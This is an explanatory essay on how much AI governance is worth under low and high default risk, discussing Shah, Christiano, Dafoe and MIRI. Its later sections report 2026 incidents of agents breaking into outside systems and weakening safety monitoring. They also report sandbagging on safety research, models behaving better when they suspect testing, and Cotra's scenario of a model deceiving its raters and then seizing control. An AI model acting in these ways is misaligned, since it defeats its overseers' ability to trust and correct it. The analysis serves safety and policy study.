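# The expected value of AI governance if the transition to advanced AI goes smoothly or badly

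## What the value of AI governance is measured against

AI governance is the laws, institutions, agreements and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. Examples include an export control on a powerful model, a treaty between rival governments, a company's rule about when to withhold a system, and the research that informs any of these. Allan Dafoe's *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) gives the term two senses. The descriptive sense is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and the normative sense is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. The value of governance is how much better the future gets when the actual processes move closer to good ones.

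The value of AI governance depends on what would happen without it. Governance seems to have little to add if companies and governments would handle the transition to advanced AI (systems that match or outperform people at most intellectual work) well anyway, and a great deal to add if they are heading for catastrophe. The *default course* is what would happen without the extra effort being considered. Someone deciding whether to fund one more policy researcher should therefore count existing laws, and laws that governments would pass regardless, as part of the default. The *marginal gain* is the improvement in expected outcome from one more unit of effort. It could be small even if all governance taken together is worth an enormous amount, if other people have already done the most useful things or soon will.

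Forecasts often don't make clear what governance they assume by default. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, is clearer than most. In its "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices with no new AI-specific measures, while in its "pragmatic mitigations" scenario they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. "Catastrophic" here includes $100 billion of damage, so these figures are not chances of extinction. The difference between the two sets of figures is an estimate of what one stated package of governance would achieve.

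The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Some respondents doubted that an AI catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier warning events to trigger protective mandates. Their low estimates already assume a lot of successful governance, so they don't show that governance matters little.

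### Slow, safe and calm

Here, a *smooth transition* is one that would probably avoid catastrophe by default, and a *rough transition* is one that would have a large chance of ending in catastrophe by default. In ordinary speech, "smooth" can also mean that technical progress is slow, or that politics and the economy stay calm, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

The speed of AI progress affects safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. The estimate rises to 10% if AI rivals or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference by saying that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. By these estimates,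 even a very fast transition would probably avoid such a catastrophe.

Slow progress can also end badly. One contributor to an essay collection from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) thinks human extinction is more likely than not, and that it could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or through a gradual loss of human power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people could permanently lose their agency without any acute catastrophe, whereas a severe catastrophe may leave recovery possible. A forecast that counts only deaths therefore misses a loss of control in which nobody dies, and includes disasters from which civilisation would recover.

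How calm the transition is also differs from how safe it is. If progress is rapid, the median expert in the same forecasting survey gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion with rapid progress, against $46 billion with slow progress. Such a world would be turbulent but might still be very likely to survive. A quiet decade would not show that the default course is safe either, because a gradual loss of control could look quiet for most of its duration.

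### Survival times value

A simple formula keeps these things apart. The research group Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives it as follows. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The expected value of the future is then the chance of survival times the expected value given survival, plus the chance of non-survival times the expected value given non-survival. If non-survival is worth almost nothing, the second product drops out, leaving

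$$V \approx S \times F$$

where *S* is the probability of survival this century and *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival.

A future under AI systems that had seized control would probably not be worth exactly zero, so Forethought counts any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as non-survival. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of the futures one considers possible. The derivation also assumes that nothing done now changes the chance of surviving *later* centuries. This is a substantial assumption, because saving a civilisation that will probably destroy itself a century later is worth much less than saving one that will last.

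Governance can raise either factor. An agreement that stops companies from skipping their own safety checks to compete raises *S*. Rules that prevent a small group from using AI to seize power permanently, or that settle how to treat AI systems if they have interests, mostly raise *F* (though a bad enough tyranny would count as non-survival). Many efforts to raise *F* need governance more than efforts to raise *S* do. A company can pay for alignment research by itself, but, as Forethought notes, the obvious steps on AI rights or the use of space require regulation, often international.

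### The same effort at 5% and at 60%

The benefit of an effort that removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe depends on the default risk. If the default risk is 5%, the effort lowers it to 4.5% and raises the chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points. If the default risk is 60%, the effort lowers it to 54% and raises the chance of survival by 6 points, twelve times as much. Both starting figures are in the range of views people hold. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answers to the survey's questions about extinction or similar outcomes were 5% or 10%. The essayist who thinks extinction more likely than not is roughly in the region of 60%.

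The table adds flourishing, with *F* set at 50% purely for illustration.

| | Default risk 5% | Default risk 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Survival before the effort | 95% | 40% |
| Survival after removing a tenth of the risk | 95.5% | 46% |
| Gain in the value of the future | 0.25 points | 3 points |
| Gain from raising *F* by one point instead | 0.95 points | 0.4 points |

The last row shows the opposite pattern. Improving what happens after survival has value only if there is survival, so it is worth more than twice as much in the safer world. Expecting a smooth transition is therefore at best a reason to think that governance can add little to one of the two factors, the chance of survival.

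For survival, though, someone who gives even odds to the two risk levels should expect a gain of 3.25 points, and more than nine tenths of that gain comes from the possibility that the risk is 60%. On these numbers, it makes sense to act as if the higher risk estimate were correct, even for someone who doubts it.

All of this assumes that the effort removes the same *proportion* of the risk in both worlds. The assumption has a basis in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. There, the good done by an extra unit of resources is the product of three factors: the scale of the problem, the share of it that a doubling of resources would solve, and how few resources it already gets. If the last two are held constant, a problem twelve times as large offers twelve times the gain. But the framework doesn't require this,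 and 80,000 Hours warns that people may be able to do very little about a huge and neglected problem. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and which many scientists believe is very hard to stop.

So the twelvefold advantage is only as good as the equal cut. If the effort removes a tenth of a 5% risk but only one part in 120 of a 60% risk, the gains are identical. It could also go the other way. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts considered worlds in which AI lets either 10% or 50% of non-experts synthesise influenza. They predicted that safeguards on proprietary models, combined with screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, would bring the risk of a human-caused epidemic back close to its baseline in both. If AI adds more risk in the 50% world, as one would expect, the same measures remove a larger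 share there. Whether AI takeover resembles ageing or DNA screening in this respect is a large part of what the estimates of governance's value disagree about. (One alternative model, which works with the logarithm of the odds of success, has effort counting most when the outcome is in doubt. And a full account would subtract what governance costs.)

### Why a likely catastrophe may be hard to prevent

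A 60% risk of catastrophe means that catastrophe happens in 60 of every 100 possible futures. A governance effort helps only in the futures among those 60 where it changes the outcome. There may be none if whatever makes catastrophe likely also makes it hard to prevent.

Facing several dangers at once has this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends comparing interventions by their effect on total risk, because preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain possible. Suppose a 60% total risk comes from two independent dangers, one with a 40% chance and the other with a one-in-three chance. Removing the 40% danger completely raises survival from 40% to about 67%, a gain of 27 points rather than 40, because the other danger would still cause a catastrophe in some of the futures where the first one would have. When total risk is 5%, this kind of loss is negligible.

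Competition can create *structural risk*, the central idea of *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). This is harm that arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people act and that no single actor causes. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, the trains worked as intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that few of them had sought. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing what one actor does would leave the level of risk basically the same. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off.

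This reduces the value of an effort aimed at a single company, since a rival may take the risk that the reformed company declines. Governance that binds everyone fares better, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it often the most effective response and sometimes the only one. But it is demanding, because the parties must agree on the problem and on where to draw lines, and they need ways to monitor those lines and punish whoever crosses them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described systems that push back against effort, sometimes with equal force, and advised putting energy where it will have lasting impact.

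A low risk can still be worth working on. *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe's slides for a talk, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that paying attention to a risk implies thinking it probable. Paying attention implies only that doing so could reduce the risk.

### Governance in ordinary futures

How concentrated the risk is depends on what form advanced AI takes. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) describes three perspectives. In the *superintelligence perspective*, an AI agent becomes far more capable than any human, perhaps suddenly. Governance would then focus on keeping the few groups likely to build such a system from racing, and on settling who controls it and who shares in its benefits. In the *ecology perspective*, many AI systems, some of them more like services or corporations than agents, together come to outdo humans, perhaps with no single moment of takeover. In the *general-purpose-technology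 perspective*, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and it changes wages, surveillance and the balance of military power even if no individual system is especially powerful.

Dafoe thinks the risk could be comparably high on all three, but on the last two, both the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread over many more scenarios. Better sensors and cyberweapons could make a government fear that its nuclear arsenal is vulnerable and tempt it to strike first. Automated surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. Competition could wear away whatever people value that does not help them compete, which he calls value erosion. None of these requires a superintelligence. A nuclear first strike threatens *S*, while value erosion may leave humanity alive with a much smaller *F*.

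In the discussion under the Future of Humanity Institute copy of the essay, a reader questioned whether competition leads to harm. The reader pointed out that consumers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, so competition often rewards safety, and argued that AI is dangerous because an unsafe system puts *other* people at risk. If that is right, governance adds most where the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe agreed that such spillovers make a race much worse, but replied that contestants can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up. When one contestant improves its chance of winning, it lowers another's, so together they invest too much in winning. On his account, the default course needs correcting even where every developer bears its own risks.

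### Preparing for a world nobody can identify yet

If nobody knows which of these futures is coming, the lasting effects of governance work matter. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written answers: researchers who know more, experts whom decision-makers trust, a larger field, and networks that help competent people get into useful positions. The figure is his judgement, with no calculation behind it. He guessed that in technical AI safety research the findings account for more of the value, though still less than half.

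Dafoe's argument for preparation draws on the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the need for global control. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on American and Soviet bargaining, espionage, public opinion and individual officials' temperaments, which nobody could have written into a plan decades earlier. There could, however, already be people who understood the problem and had access to those in power. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead to fail for the same reason, but he expects the people who worked on it to be better placed to write the plan needed when the time comes.

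This makes the choice between the 5% world and the 60% world matter less. A treaty drafted for one scenario may be useless in the other, but a trusted adviser who understands verification, chips and diplomacy can be useful in both, so a funder can build that capacity before knowing which scenario is real. The 80% figure has probably fallen since 2020. Dafoe noted that written products matter more as particular problems become clearer and more urgent, and by June 2026 the US government was already suspending foreign nationals' access to two of the AI company Anthropic's models. Officials needed specific answers as well as competent people for that decision.

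## Rohin Shah's 2019 estimate of a 90% chance of safety by default

In August 2019 Rohin Shah told the research group AI Impacts that advanced AI had about a 90% chance of being safe without extra effort from people like him, and he gave detailed reasons for expecting a smooth transition. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and he now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, called the 90% estimate unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

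### What the 90% covers

Shah's 90% estimate, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), is the chance that advanced AI systems will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even if current longtermists do nothing more about it. This is a narrower claim than "AI will go well". An AI system optimises adversarially when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. Longtermists think that improving the far future is a major moral priority, and many of the people then working on AI safety were longtermists.

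So the 90% doesn't cover terrorists who use AI to design a virus, wars that AI makes more likely, or the structural risks Dafoe worries about. It also doesn't cover a future in which people hand the economy over to AI systems bit by bit until they have no say in it. Shah raised that scenario himself, agreed that it could amount to losing the future, and admitted that he kept leaving it out. A takeover that leaves people alive is a borderline case, since the estimate is worded only in terms of extinction. Shah later wrote that, to be consistent, he would have to put the chance of such a takeover at 10% or less too.

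The estimate is also extremely rough. Shah first said 80 to 90%, then 90%, and then that 90% felt far too confident, because nobody can predict the future. He later wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. An 80 to 95% chance of safety means a 5 to 20% risk, so the most that extra effort could achieve varies by a factor of four.

The figure is also Shah's view before he gave any weight to other researchers' opinions. He considered himself optimistic compared with other alignment researchers (who try to get AI systems to do what their developers intend), so deferring to them would have lowered the figure. Shah's estimate differed greatly from that of the philosopher Will MacAskill, but when they discussed it, they agreed about most of the considerations and differed over how to combine them.

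### Why Shah expected developers to fix the problem

Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. He thought AI twice as capable as a human would come before AI three or four times as capable, with no jump in a week from below human level to vastly above it. Progress could still be fast. AI systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone. Developers would notice these failures, find the cause and correct it, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

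Shah expected others to dispute his claim that developers would correct the cause of a problem rather than patch the symptom and release the system again. He cited unfair treatment by AI systems as a precedent, since a great deal of research on fairness followed once people noticed it. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent therefore supports the idea that researchers respond to visible problems, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would stop deployment when necessary.

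This argument could fail if an AI system hid its aims, because people would then have no warning. Shah thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, because otherwise they would switch it off. But he would be very surprised if the first serious deception were also the fatal one. He expected someone to catch an AI system deliberately hiding information in a less dangerous setting, and to investigate.

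Shah's other reasons mattered less to his estimate. He guessed that more powerful systems would become easier to understand because they would learn the concepts people use, such as objects, causes and deception, which are useful for predicting the world. A researcher might then find the part of a neural network that responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another. Shah called this raw intuition. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and an all-purpose intelligence that pursues it, a division assumed in many classic arguments for AI risk. He expected something closer to a bundle of habits that training had rewarded. When an interviewer asked why that would make AI safer, he said he didn't know that it would, but that it made him less sure of the arguments for danger.

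Almost everything therefore rests on gradual progress. If progress were sudden, Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted this figure even less than his others. The two numbers constrain each other. Let *p* be the chance of a sudden jump and *r* the risk if progress is gradual. Then

$$0.7\,p + r\,(1-p) = 0.1$$

Even if gradual progress carried no risk, *p* could be at most one in seven. Someone who thinks a sudden jump is 50% likely but agrees with Shah about everything else should put the overall risk at 35% or more.

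### Christiano's argument that few things can cost a tenth of the future

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, reached a similar number by a different argument. In Shah's summary of the conversation in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano started by observing that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. Seven of them, acting independently, would leave less than half of the value, and a hundred would leave about one part in 38,000. So before looking at any details, one should doubt that a given thing would cause such a large reduction. A further reason for optimism is that people will obviously try to build AI that does what they want.

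Two commenters on the newsletter disagreed. One imagined several death stars, each of which would destroy nine tenths of whatever value the others left. They could all exist, and the future would then be worth very little. The other imagined three dangers, each certain to ruin the future if nobody worked on it. Fixing one or two would gain nothing, because the future would keep its value only if all three were fixed.

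The argument assumes that the future is still worth a lot, which somebody who already expects catastrophe has no reason to grant. It also gives only a starting point, which evidence about AI itself should quickly outweigh. A technology that might outthink humanity is much more likely than a randomly chosen thing to be among the few that can reduce the future's value by a tenth.

Christiano looked at the details and saw two main arguments for doom. A treacherous system would behave well until it could win, so nobody could tell it from a trustworthy one in advance. And nobody has a precise enough definition of "doing the right thing" to select for it. But he thought these arguments could fail in several ways. There might be no problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to avoid doom. If each had an independent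 one-half chance, the risk would be 12.5%, but they are probably not independent, because a very hard problem would rule out more than one of them.

Christiano concluded that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. That estimate takes some governance into account, because he counted an agreement not to build the AI as one way to avoid the risk. The figure would be higher if the world could not coordinate.

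### Ten points at most

If Shah was right, extra effort could raise the chance of avoiding this catastrophe by at most ten percentage points, and that would require eliminating the risk. Christiano guessed that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve the expected loss, from 10% to 5%. One more researcher would add a tiny fraction of that gain.

The expected value of AI governance work is still very large if the chance of safety by default is 90%. Suppose 10,000 person-years of work would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, with each year contributing equally. One person-year would then lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 200,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 40,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later. Returns probably diminish, so the next year of work would achieve less than this average, but it could achieve far less and still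 compare well with most other things a person could do.

A reader objected to Shah that a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe sounds like a reason to devote many more resources to AI risk. Shah replied that he wasn't arguing that nobody should work on AI risk, only that longtermists were overestimating it. Someone who accepted a shaky 10% estimate might decide that biosecurity or global governance mattered more. So his estimate bears on how AI safety compares with other causes, and might move some people *towards* governance.

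The ceiling of ten percentage points also applies only to conflict between people and AI systems. Governance could bring further gains by preventing an AI-assisted war or a permanent tyranny, but Shah did not estimate those gains.

### Why racing worried Shah more later

In 2019 Shah thought competition would do little to make AI developers reckless. He told AI Impacts that nuclear deterrence works because each side can threaten to hurt the other, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. He also thought rivals' relative power would shift continuously, with no finish line to cross first. Racing a little harder would give a developer slightly more influence but also slightly raise the risk of extinction, which he considered a bad trade for everyone.

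Whether racing is a bad trade for a developer depends on the probabilities and the stakes. Suppose racing raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points and the risk of extinction by one. Racing is then worthwhile for the developer unless it considers extinction more than ten times as bad as winning is good. A developer that doesn't believe in the risk sees no downside. Shah allowed for both cases in the Alignment Newsletter, saying he would worry more if some developers of powerful AI denied a real danger, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage.

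In the discussion that followed, Shah wrote that he had become less optimistic about race dynamics over the previous week, mostly from talking to people at the Future of Humanity Institute and its governance centre. He was unsure how much to change his view and remained broadly optimistic. Technical research can't resolve this doubt, because a careful company can correct its own systems but can't make a rival do the same.

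Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described the problem more recently in an interview with Tom Reed. Irving thinks that a group of fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to, but that none of the company heads wants to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally.

### Shah's view in December 2025

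Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025. Shah still thought catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals disastrously different from people's) plausible but unlikely. He had found no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default.

Wiblin objected that there are several such arguments. Inaccurate feedback could teach AI systems to deceive the people who rate them, and current models already lie, scheme and cheat to get reward, which might get worse. Shah answered, in the 80,000 Hours transcript, that developers train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, so the natural prediction is that a model will grab whatever reward it can within that time. He said a model would need a much longer horizon to want to take over the world. Shah knew of no argument that rules out short tasks producing long-range goals, but he didn't think that was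 the likely result. Most of the reported cases of scheming looked to him like a model playing an incompetent villain from science fiction, or defending values its developers had wanted it to have.

Shah thought that current systems had barely tested the difficulties that first worried him, which begin when AI systems reason in ways people can't follow, so he did not base his optimism on how pleasant current models are. He still relied on people seeing the underlying problems early and working on them. But he acknowledged a gap in this reasoning, because AI systems at some point become able to take over, and a system that knows where that point lies could behave well until it gets there.

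Wiblin also asked whether a company could react quickly to a new safety problem. Shah agreed that to some extent it can't. A model such as Google's Gemini must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can damage others in ways nobody foresaw. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they don't solve everything. He advised outsiders to think of the companies as apathetic because, although they care, they can manage only a few safety improvements at a time. This qualifies the 2019 picture, in which noticing a problem was most of the work of fixing it. An earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, adds another qualification, that knowing how to align AI is not enough if managers pick the wrong methods or can't apply them.

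If AI systems start to speed up AI research, Shah expects them to speed up alignment research nearly as much, because the two kinds of work are so similar. But governance takes different skills, and governments may not be willing to use AI for it. Wiblin replied that some nonprofits were already planning to. Shah agreed, but said they are a small part of governance. He also said that if he had to change careers, working out how to accelerate governance was one of the two things he would do. Shah is a leading optimist about alignment and still thinks governance may fall behind, so expecting AI systems to be controllable doesn't commit anyone to thinking that governance has little to add.

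Shah dislikes one kind of governance, public commitments by companies, because researchers change their minds. A few years earlier, many had wanted to train models on writing about alignment, and now many would rather remove it, so a promise to include it would have locked in a mistake. Wiblin pointed out that commitments help companies resist temptation and coordinate, and give outsiders something definite to demand. Shah replied mainly that commitments don't bind companies. Anthropic's first safety policy used the word "commit" freely, and later versions dropped much of that wording. Shah would rather have outside auditors with deep access judge what companies actually do, and he agreed with Wiblin that central banks' supervision of commercial banks is almost exactly the right model.

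### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models it was testing had broken into real outside systems.

Shah's mechanism predicts that failures short of catastrophe come first, and they did. These failures also partly fit what he said in December. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the main motive of OpenAI's agents seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated scores. That resembles the short-term reward-seeking Shah expected and is very different from a plan to rule the world. *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, calls this kind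 of failure "bounded misalignment", in which a model does its task in a wrong or excessive way but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. The essay predicts warning signs before anything worse, and argues that misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, because staying exactly level would be an unlikely coincidence.

Christiano draws a more worrying conclusion from the same event. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If he is right, the short-term pursuit of reward can lead agents to do most of what a takeover attempt would involve, and the fact that it is short-term is less reassuring than Shah suggested.

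Developers responded, which is the second half of Shah's mechanism. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test that found several gaps in how OpenAI watched its agents. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

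Both companies also gave outsiders access. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. This is close to the arrangement Shah had wanted. OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The outsiders can publish their findings, but the companies can redact some of them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic redacted much of an earlier METR report on how far its AI was speeding up the company's research.

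Governments moved later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In early December Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. And Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) says that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline puts into practice an accord the White House had reached with companies in September, which is voluntary. (Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.)

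An optimist can say that this shows problems being corrected. People saw the failures, nobody died, and within five months there was more monitoring, more outside scrutiny and a lawsuit. Newer models also behaved better in some tests. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplaces.

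A pessimist can point out that the problems kept recurring in new forms. In October, after the disclosures had begun, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In November, its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, against 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. The gap also counts against Shah's expectation that AI would speed up alignment research as readily as other research.

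Detection may also be getting harder. The newer Claude models that attacked less also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be because they thought they were being watched. Christiano warned in a lecture that AI systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which would be what Shah's critics feared in 2019, a fix for the symptom and not the underlying problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A year earlier, Shah had guessed that reading models' reasoning would stay useful for another four or five years.

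On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports the first half of Shah's mechanism much better than the second. Failures did appear before any catastrophe, and developers reacted to them. But there is little sign yet that developers have removed the causes, and most of their reactions depend on the companies' continued goodwill.

### How far Christiano has moved

In 2019 Christiano said that evidence from more powerful systems, such as a treacherous turn that stopped short of catastrophe, would change his mind. His estimates have since risen a lot, although they measure different things.

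| Year | What Christiano estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Expected value lost to AI risk | About 10% |
| 2021 | Expected value lost to failures of alignment | 10–20% |
| 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |
| 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |

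The 2021 figure comes from an interview on the podcast AXRP, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives the 2023 figures. Takeover makes up less than half of the 46%. The rest, which Shah's 90% does not cover, is extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and mistakes such as a permanent dystopia.

Christiano gave the one-year estimate to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, along with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover that soon would need superintelligence, a 10% risk implies at least a 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his reasons include the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano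 wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to overtake it. He admits that few people share this view.

### What "default" leaves out

The 2026 responses raise a difficulty for any estimate like Shah's. He gave two versions of the default. In one, current longtermists make no additional effort. In the other, which he described near the end of the interview with AI Impacts, the AI safety field vanishes, but its past work remains, and so do conscientious AI researchers. He said his 90% was for this second version. Neither version removes governments, courts or ordinary company caution.

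It is hard to sort the events of 2026 by this rule. California's lawsuit probably belongs to the default, since states sue companies over many kinds of harm. METR's investigations and the idea of embedding outside assessors are harder to place, because people who have worried about AI takeover for years supplied much of the expertise for both. Shah now runs a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Christiano has been head of AI safety at a US government agency and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The estimate excludes further help from such people, who are now part of how companies and governments notice mistakes.

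Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 30% with no AI governance, 10% with the laws, audits and lawsuits that people will in fact produce, and 8% with one more well-chosen programme. The expected effort then reduces the risk by 20 percentage points, and the new programme would reduce it by two more. Someone who takes "10% by default" to mean "10% without governance" will conclude that all governance together could reduce the risk by at most ten points, which is half the reduction the expected effort provides. If enough people stopped working on governance because the risk was only 10%, the risk would rise above 10%.

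Christiano's latest estimates are better in this respect because he attaches them to a policy. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he said that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. He gave no number for that case, so we still don't know how much slowing down would reduce the risk.

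For someone deciding what to do now, the monitoring and audits already in place are part of the default. Future responses are harder to classify, because each depends on somebody having prepared it. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners in November 2026 that he expects it will take another warning at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in to slow the AI race meaningfully. Tough rules don't yet have the two-thirds majorities in Congress (67 senators and 290 representatives) needed to override a president's veto. He argues that when the next shock comes, Congress's response will depend on which proposals are ready. A forecaster may be right to assume that governments will react to that shock, but their response still depends on someone writing the proposals.

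## The argument that the default course ends in extinction

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that developers probably won't notice failures and correct them in time, whereas Shah expects that they will. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that worked mainly on technical alignment research until 2023 and has since turned towards policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher speak for its Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole. They don't give a numerical estimate of the risk, but they write that if humanity has to face the challenges of advanced AI soon, it "will probably lose", which implies a risk of catastrophe above 50%.

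### From superintelligence to loss of control

The argument starts with Barnett and Scher's forecast that AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a decade, and perhaps much faster. The result would be artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity, such as science, business and war. Competition would push developers to let these systems pursue long-term goals with very little supervision.

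Nobody would know what goals a superintelligence had. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, which doesn't tell them why it behaves that way. According to Barnett and Scher, researchers can't properly inspect the motives of today's leading systems, and don't know how to do so even in principle. Researchers also have no robust way to give a system the goals they want, and finding one may take decades. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to take control from people and would probably have reason to. So Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably followed by extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and it would make little difference whether the United States or China built it first.

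This argument has a gap, because an AI system's goals could be fine even if nobody can check them. Barnett and Scher leave the case that the goals would be bad to earlier work, including Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022).

### Cotra's path to takeover

Cotra argued that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. First, companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, without pausing before those systems could defeat humanity. Second, companies can produce AI that does frontier science with one training method alone, in which people rate a model's work on many kinds of task and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. Third, companies make their models behave well day to day but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

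Her argument follows an imaginary model called Alex. Training makes Alex a good planner, and Alex understands that it is being trained. Because the people rating it make mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns a higher rating than honesty does, so training pushes Alex to deceive them when that pays. As long as people are in control, its best strategy is to look trustworthy. Later, many copies of Alex do research faster than anyone can follow, and seizing control becomes the better strategy almost whatever Alex wants. If it wants high ratings, it can guarantee them forever, and if it wants something else, it gains the freedom and resources to pursue it. Punishing a failed attempt might only teach Alex to be more patient. (Christiano's observation that penalised models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly is a mild version of this.)

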